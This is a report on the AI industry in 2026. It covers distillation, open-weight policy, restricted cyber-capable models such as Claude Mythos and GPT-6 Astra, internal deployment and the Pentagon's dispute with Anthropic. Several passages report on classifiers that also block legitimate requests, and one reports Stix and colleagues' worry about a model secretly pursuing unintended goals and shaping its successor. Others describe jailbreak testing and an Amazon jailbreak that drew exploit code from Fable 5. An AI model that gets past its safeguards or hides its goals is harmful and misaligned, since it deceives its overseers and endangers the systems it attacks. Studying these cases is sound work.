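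Distillation can't replace most of the work of training. Suppose each of the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot contained 2,000 tokens. They would total about 7 billion tokens, while large models learn from trillions in the first stage of training. The answers are more useful later, when developers use a smaller number of good examples to teach a model to reason, write programs and use tools. A rival therefore still needs chips and engineers, but it can save much of the cost of creating those examples.

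Developers can make distillation harder. The Insider reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about copying attempts in April 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which it thought would make Claude's reasoning harder to extract. But honest customers may have used that feature too, and a laboratory that refuses too many of them loses revenue.

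A rival that stole a model's weights would have the whole model without training anything. In the clearest early case, Meta gave the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Spies and dishonest employees can also steal technical knowledge. In January 2026 a jury in California convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to help Chinese firms. Nobody has shown publicly that theft explains how any of the leading open models caught up, but a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public proof is weak evidence about how often theft happens.

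### Has AI become a commodity?

Andy Jones feared in 2020 that if several companies trained similar models, competition would push the profit on each towards zero. The price of any fixed level of ability has since fallen sharply. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions had fallen by a factor of 40 each year. AISI compared the cost of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents.

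Yet frontier companies' revenue has risen quickly. Anthropic took in more than three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. Customers paid for its newest models even though they could have had the abilities of older ones almost for free.

Customers may have good reason to pay more for the newest closed model. Suppose a company uses a model for a job, and each failure costs $50 of an employee's time. If the closed model fails 10% of the time and a free one fails 20%, the closed model saves an average of $5 per job, so the company should be willing to pay up to $5 more per job for it, however little the free one costs to run. Once a free model also fails only 10% of the time, the closed model's developer can no longer charge that premium. By then, though, the developer may have a new model that fails 5% of the time, or one that can do jobs no earlier model could.

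This explains how old abilities can get cheaper while the newest remain expensive, but the developer has to earn its money quickly. The hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to train and earns two cents per answer needs 50 billion answers to break even. If the margin disappears as soon as an open model catches up, the developer must sell 3.1 billion answers a month with a 16-month lead, about what GPT-4 had over Llama-3-405B, or 12.5 billion a month with a four-month lead. In practice, many customers stay after a rival catches up, because switching takes work or they value the developer's support and security.

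Closed rivals may threaten the premium more than open ones. In mid-April 2026, the best widely available models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored within three points of one another on Epoch AI's index, while open models trailed the frontier by an average of eight points. The four companies had spent enormous sums to build models that performed almost equally well, as Jones had feared.

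A shortage of chips has probably delayed a price war among AI companies, since a company already at full capacity gains little by undercutting its competitors. At launch, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of text answers and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new users because it lacked computing power, The Insider reports. Other companies can serve an open model once they have its weights, but they need chips too.

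Jones's fear was about profit, so rising revenue doesn't refute it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI made an operating loss in the third quarter. Companies that give their models away have far less revenue. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026), about a fortieth of Anthropic's. Investors nevertheless valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, evidently because they expected it to find a way to charge. The evidence so far supports Jones's view for older models but is inconclusive for the newest. If progress at the frontier slowed for a year or two, open models would catch up and the premium would probably shrink.

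### Should governments restrict open weights?

The main argument for restrictions is that nobody can undo a release or watch for misuse afterwards. AISI also points out that users can often remove a model's built-in safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting hacking tasks in the British and American tests. It completed the full simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. If open models lag by four to seven months, defenders have that long to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers can use similar abilities without supervision.

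This argument is strongest for models with the few abilities that could cause disasters, and much weaker for models that mainly help people write and program. A government could therefore test models before release and forbid publishing only those above some level of danger. It would have to choose that level without knowing how capable a published model might become, since people may later find ways to make it more capable than it was in the tests.

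Open weights also have benefits that an API can't fully match, such as privacy for users and access to a model's internal workings for safety researchers, including some at AISI. Defenders use open models too. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used open-weight models to help fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

Restrictions would also reduce competition. A ban on publishing powerful models would help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their prices up, even if they supported it only for safety reasons. Using the same safety test for open and closed models would be easier to defend, but the test would be harder for open models to pass because their developers can't rely on monitoring after release. Supporters of restrictions think this reflects a real difference in risk, while opponents think it favours the companies already in the lead.

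A national ban on publishing model weights might achieve little if developers elsewhere kept publishing theirs. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Chips are one such chokepoint, since a government can withhold them before anyone trains the model. By mid-October 2026, the United States had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. Zhou describes the US approach as a mix of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

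China may restrict its own developers first. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a top-ten place worldwide on relevant leaderboards among the draft's technical thresholds. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold. The draft exempts access through an API, so foreigners could still pay to use the strongest Chinese models even if Beijing refused to let them download the weights. According to ChinaTalk, companies already have to register planned exports of the listed technologies while the government decides on the final rules. Neither the proposed controls nor the registration requirement could recall copies that foreign users have already downloaded.

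## Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and models held back

In 2026, while Chinese companies were publishing the weights of near-frontier models, Anthropic and OpenAI each finished a model but limited who could buy the full version. Each company said its model was too good at breaking into computers. They may also have lacked the chips to serve more customers, or seen an advantage in keeping the models scarce.

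### Project Glasswing

The public first heard of Claude Mythos when Anthropic accidentally left a draft blog post exposed. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic warned in the draft of a coming wave of models that would exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside organisations that would use the model to find flaws in their own systems: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and could scan open-source programs as well as their own.

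Anthropic offered these organisations up to $100 million of free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. They used the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud service. Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. It also gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

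Anthropic told the public that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described only flaws that had already been repaired, such as a 27-year-old one that let attackers crash computers running the OpenBSD operating system. For many of the others, it published cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document that doesn't reveal the document's contents. Once a flaw is repaired, Anthropic can release the document, and outsiders can check it against the hash to confirm that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April.

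By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, provided they met its security conditions.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few Glasswing partners.

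Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the public version uses smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to detect requests and answers that could help an attacker. Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests, so Anthropic set them to also block many that were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A programmer looking for bugs in their own code may therefore have their request blocked and get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

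Three days after the release, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend both models. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July. At that point, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models. Glasswing members moved to a level called Specialized Access. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. Both again use the same underlying model, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists both at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

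### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted one ability of GPT-6 Astra and released the rest. Under the company's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the first model at this level. In one test, Astra prepared a web page that, when opened, launched an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

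OpenAI released Astra to organisations in its Daybreak programme on 3 September and planned to give paying ChatGPT users and API developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Fortune (2026) reports that approved Daybreak customers can use the model for common defensive tasks. Only a small group of "alpha testers" could use its full abilities at launch, but OpenAI planned to let more users do advanced defensive work through a scheme called Daybreak Blue.

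OpenAI tested Astra with requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the rest got through, OpenAI added classifiers and monitored risky accounts more closely. It warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

### Danger, computing power or profit

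A company may hold a model back because the model is dangerous, because computing power is short, or because doing so gives it a commercial advantage, and it would behave somewhat differently in each case.

| Explanation | Who should get access first | What should stay restricted | When access should widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Organisations that can repair widely used software | Hacking and other harmful abilities | When safeguards work or defenders have had time to prepare |
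| Shortage of computing power | Customers who will pay the most for each token | All heavy use, however harmless | When new chips arrive or the model becomes cheaper to run |
| Commercial advantage or publicity | Large customers, investors and famous names | Whatever would help rivals | When rivals offer something similar |

The best outside evidence of danger comes from the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company's network. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of the attack, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It finished them all in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

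These attempts were easier than many real attacks. AISI told the model to attack, gave it access to a network with no active defenders, and did not penalise it for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. Mythos Preview also failed a simulation of an industrial control system, though The Decoder reports that a later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

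Price alone would not have kept serious criminals away. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt. At Anthropic's list price, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 if all were input and $12,500 if all were output. At a 30% success rate, each network taken over would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, which a gang that extorts money from companies could easily afford.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several tests and its release caused no disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces much of this disagreement to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview. On a combination of hacking benchmarks, the version that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (with a 90% range of three to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was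 about three months ahead.

Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws that have already been found. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Published reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners a large budget for searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was notably better than earlier tools.

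Claude Mythos Preview was probably dangerous, mainly because it could turn software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic may also have had other reasons for holding it back.

### Evidence on capacity and commercial motives

In its April announcement, Anthropic said it was holding back Claude Mythos Preview because safeguards were missing, and did not mention a shortage of chips. But the model's high price was consistent with a shortage. By November Anthropic was charging less than a third as much for a better model. In early July it also let subscribers spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and from 8 July it charged for that model separately. Anthropic would have set similar prices and limits for a large model that is expensive to run even if it had plenty of chips.

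We can learn little about Anthropic's capacity from the free use it offered. The offer was worth $100 million, or 800 billion output tokens at the list price. That was only about 0.6% of what customers paid Anthropic in the first half of 2026, so even a company with few spare chips could have provided it.

A chip shortage can't explain why Anthropic sells Fable to everyone but Mythos only to approved organisations. They are the same underlying model, so an answer from either should cost about the same to produce. A shortage can't easily explain Astra's restrictions either, because OpenAI offered the model to millions of paying users but limited what they could do with it.

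Commercial motives are harder to test because the best partners for defence were also valuable business partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the world's computing, but they also resell Claude, and Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic. The Linux Foundation, however, was unlikely to become a big customer. Google sells competing models, so its inclusion also counts against the idea that Anthropic mainly wanted to keep Mythos Preview from its rivals.

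Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, which suggests that it isn't using restrictions to create an expensive premium product. But it can profit from the restrictions in other ways. Its own security product, Claude Security, now runs on Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Competing security companies need Anthropic's approval to use the model.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to widen access as well as to control it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue. According to Dataconomy (2026), OpenAI had planned in April to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, more broadly than Anthropic offered Mythos Preview. This competition may have helped persuade Anthropic to admit more organisations, though the improving safeguards would have had the same effect.

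Holding a model back also attracts attention, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release implies that it has built the most powerful one. Critics made the same point about GPT-2 in 2019, when the danger turned out to be small. AISI's results make the claim about Mythos Preview much more credible, though an accurate warning can still bring a company useful publicity.

Danger therefore best explains why the version with fewer safeguards has stayed restricted since June. The nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are harder to explain, because Anthropic withheld the model for harmless work too. It may have needed that time to build classifiers, to find enough chips, or both. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch, which fits its explanation. Outsiders can't rule out a chip shortage, because Anthropic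 hasn't published how much spare computing power it had in April or what Mythos Preview cost to run.

### Why a company might keep a model to itself

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined internal deployment, in which nobody outside the company can use the model. Most of the team worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

One argument for holding models back is that a company may eventually earn more by using its best model than by selling it. The most valuable work a model could do for an AI company is AI research, which depends on a few hundred researchers who are scarce and expensive to hire. If the model could do their jobs, the company could run many copies and build the next model sooner. That model would speed up research again, so a small lead might grow into one that rivals could not close.

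Suppose a company has enough chips to sell 100 million answers a day, each at two cents above the cost of running the model. If it uses those chips for its own research for 100 days, it gives up $200 million. This is profitable if the research brings the next model forward by a month and that month is worth more than $200 million. Keeping the model private also stops rivals from training on its answers or learning how good it is.

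Anthropic could not pay for its computing contracts for long without customers. Stix and colleagues expected companies to reduce outside access as they approached AGI, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. So far the companies have mostly used models internally for a while before selling access to them.

That delay can be long. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues found few such examples because companies publish little about internal use.

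Outsiders may not know what an internal model can do, since a company does not have to publish test results for a product it isn't selling. They also can't see which safeguards the model has, and researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which answer every request, including harmful ones. Nor do outsiders know what the company lets the model do, such as start experiments, change the company's code or help train its successor. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had no public evidence about these permissions, so this part of their account was speculative.

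They worried most about a model that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If staff used it to write the code for its successor, it could influence the successor without anybody outside the company knowing the original existed. They also warned that a company whose research suddenly accelerated could gain enormous power before a government noticed.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

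On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal model, which nobody outside the company can use, had solved a famous problem about the equations for fluid motion. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time.

OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Its agents found the proof after about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's account in Willison (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the effort after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of the problems.

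Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI told him its model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked whether the model had trained on their drafts. OpenAI denies that the model drew on his unpublished work. Nobody outside the company can check this, because only OpenAI has the model and its training data.

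On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it judged significant. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. That figure seems to leave out failed attempts, in which case finding a proof takes more computing in total.

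Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. But a Lean proof can differ from the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work, though Hansen thought the Lean version probably did solve the problem.

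OpenAI published some summaries of the model's reasoning and figures on how many problems it had tried, but not the prompts or the model's name. Mathematicians could therefore slowly check the proofs, but they could not repeat the experiment or find out how much help the model had needed. Later that month, OpenAI claimed another major result, in mathematical physics, and kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

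The October release gave mathematicians a great deal of free material and gave OpenAI publicity for a product it could sell later. OpenAI said it was working to release the model but did not explain what else its staff were using it for. Those other uses could be worth far more to the company than the proofs.

### Who loses from selective access

Some companies in Project Glasswing sell security services. One of them, Palo Alto Networks, told customers that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. A small competitor without access would find that hard to match. The start-up XBOW also got Mythos Preview, so small firms were not entirely excluded, but they depended on being invited or approved.

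Foreign governments had little say over who could use Claude Mythos Preview. All eleven named partners had their headquarters in the United States, and Anthropic discussed the model's abilities with American officials. Britain was better placed than most countries because its AI Security Institute could test the model. Other governments had to wait for American companies to fix the software their hospitals and power grids used.

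Defenders outside the chosen group benefit when someone fixes software they use, but only if they install the update. Attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. Hospitals and small companies with few technical staff are often slow to update. They also had less time than Anthropic's restrictions might suggest, because the open-weight Kimi K3 completed the same simulated attack once in July, three months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not open its wider application scheme until October.

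When a developer holds back a model, independent researchers lose the chance to check the developer's claims. Epoch AI had to judge Mythos Preview from about fifteen sets of published results, several of them from the developers themselves. It couldn't test for itself whether an older model would have found the same flaws with the same budget, though that would have settled much of the argument.

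### The developers' reply and proposals for wider access

Anthropic and OpenAI reply that the restrictions are narrow or temporary and that people without access benefit anyway. Anthropic says it used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found, by the model's estimate, 6,202 serious flaws. Repairing these helps everyone who uses the software. Fable gives the public most of what the restricted model can do, and Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 block about 55% fewer legitimate requests than those in Fable 5.1. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI describes offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models.

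This is a good answer for ordinary software users, but a much weaker one for a security company that competes with an approved one, or for a researcher who doubts a developer's claims. For example, a mathematician with free access to ChatGPT still can't examine the unreleased model that produced the proofs.

Anthropic promised in June to give the US government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It would provide staff and computing power so that officials could test each model and its safeguards before a broad release. The company also set up a programme for outside researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards, and called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

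Stix and colleagues would start earlier, before a company's staff begin using a model widely. They want the company to test the model for hidden goals, decide which employees may use it and for what, and create two internal bodies to oversee its use. The company would also share a description of the model's abilities and safeguards with selected government agencies. In return, the government might help the company get electricity and guard against spies. These are recommendations, so a company in a close race could ignore them.

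The mathematicians who advise OpenAI want laboratories to publish results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed only part of this advice in October.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outside auditors should be able to examine a model's internal workings, retrain it and read about how the developer built it, as well as ask it questions. They could do this on the developer's premises or through a secure connection, so that the weights stay with the developer. The same year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models in good faith. This would protect researchers who already have access, but would not help those a developer had turned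 away.

Anthropic suggested in April 2026 that an independent body might eventually take over projects like Glasswing. In its October programme, Anthropic still decided who qualified, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

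## US government pressure on AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice tried to change the terms that Anthropic sets for customers' use of its models. In February the Pentagon demanded that the company drop two limits on military use. In June an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all its customers. The government had paid for very little of Anthropic's research, but it had power through the law and through its importance to companies that Anthropic depends on.

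### The uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That was at most about $100 million a year, roughly 2% of the company's 2025 revenue.

The most detailed public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms allowed military users some uses denied to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill people without human control. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through its contract. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or switch off a model already running on military systems.

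In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance of Americans and on weapons that Claude would run by itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough because surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. He also thought Claude was too unreliable to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services, which left little room for compromise.

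The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company to ask for an exception. A commander under attack might not have time for that. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

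On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply-chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, which gives government orders priority, to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, because the label treats a supplier as a danger to national security, while the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

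### How the ban took effect

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the supply-chain label and that no company doing business with the armed forces could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so this ban could have stopped them from supplying much of Anthropic's computing power.

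Several agencies blocked Claude the same day, and others followed within a week. A few officials were able to cut off the supplier without a vote in Congress, which would have to approve funding for a government-run AGI project.

The Pentagon's formal order of 3 March was narrower than Hegseth's post. It relied on two laws that let the defence secretary exclude a risky supplier from certain government purchases: Section 3252, which covers sensitive national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Lin found that Section 3252 did not let Hegseth keep Anthropic out of other agencies or make every military contractor stop dealing with the company.

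Michael gave the reasons for the label in a four-page memo dated three days after the posts. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it had no technical means of doing this, and the government did not rebut that evidence. On 4 March, a day after the formal order, Michael sent Amodei revised contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

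### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 label in California and the FASCSA label in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend that label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of decisions about military technology during a conflict.

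Anthropic won in court in California on 27 August and lost in Washington on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how differences between the two laws contributed to the different outcomes.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
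| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Was the label a punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it followed a contract dispute |
| Should the Pentagon have heard Anthropic first? | Yes | No, a hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Judge Lin set the label aside | Two judges to one upheld the label |

The majority in Washington decided that training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating the product, whatever the motive. It had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law, so she thought it must refer to similarly hostile or deceptive acts.

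The majority's interpretation could apply to many suppliers. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills. If an ordinary ability like this creates a supply-chain risk, the law does little to limit whom the Pentagon can exclude, and companies must rely on officials to use the power sensibly.

The courts also drew opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted. Lin pointed to Hegseth's post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance" and to Michael's memo complaining that the company was hostile in the press. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy, and that the Pentagon's ultimatum concerned the contract. Both accounts may be partly right. A contract dispute explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from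 dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Contractors may still struggle to tell whether the ban covers products such as accounting software that runs on Claude, and some may drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

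On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they told the court the Pentagon had announced its decision first and supplied the reasons later. They also warned that developers would hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban.

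On 18 November the government urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, saying it raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and courts of appeals rarely grant full-court rehearings.

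Investors backed Anthropic despite the label. The company had warned the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but its stock market listing in November raised a record sum. Other parts of the government also kept working with it. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA started using Claude Mythos Preview in April.

### The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

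Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the government applied export controls to both. According to *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, a notice from the digital-policy project CADE, the order required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models, but did not require a general shutdown.

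American export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Steptoe, an American law firm, explains that Anthropic would therefore have needed licences covering all its foreign users, wherever they lived.

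The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking foreign connections. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to know their users' nationalities.

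The government does not appear to have published the order. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*, an entry in a database of regulations, cites Anthropic's statement as its source. Steptoe cites press reports of a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei. A letter would have been normal, because the Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular product by writing to its maker, without issuing a public rule. But outsiders don't know which legal provision the letter cited, what evidence officials had or what they demanded in return for lifting the controls.

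It was also debatable whether export law covered the models, because foreign customers received answers from Anthropic's servers, not the models' weights. In older guidance on cloud computing, the Commerce Department generally did not treat remote use of software as exporting it. Officials could reply that someone can learn to break into a network from a model's answers just as well as from a technical document. The government lifted the controls before any court ruled on the question.

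### The jailbreak behind the order

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the concern with senior officials, according to an Axios report that Steptoe summarises. Amazon's warning was probably sincere, because although it competes with Anthropic, it is also a large shareholder and resells Claude, so it had more to lose than to gain from a shutdown.

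Anthropic objected that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow problem. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit reproduced it, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot. If these results are right, the order kept almost nothing dangerous from foreigners, who could have done the same with a Chinese model.

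But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. The comparison also covers only the examples that Amazon reported. Officials may have feared that the same method, or a similar one, would unlock hacking abilities that weaker models lacked. Anthropic said the method had not done so and had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the safeguards had blocked as a precaution.

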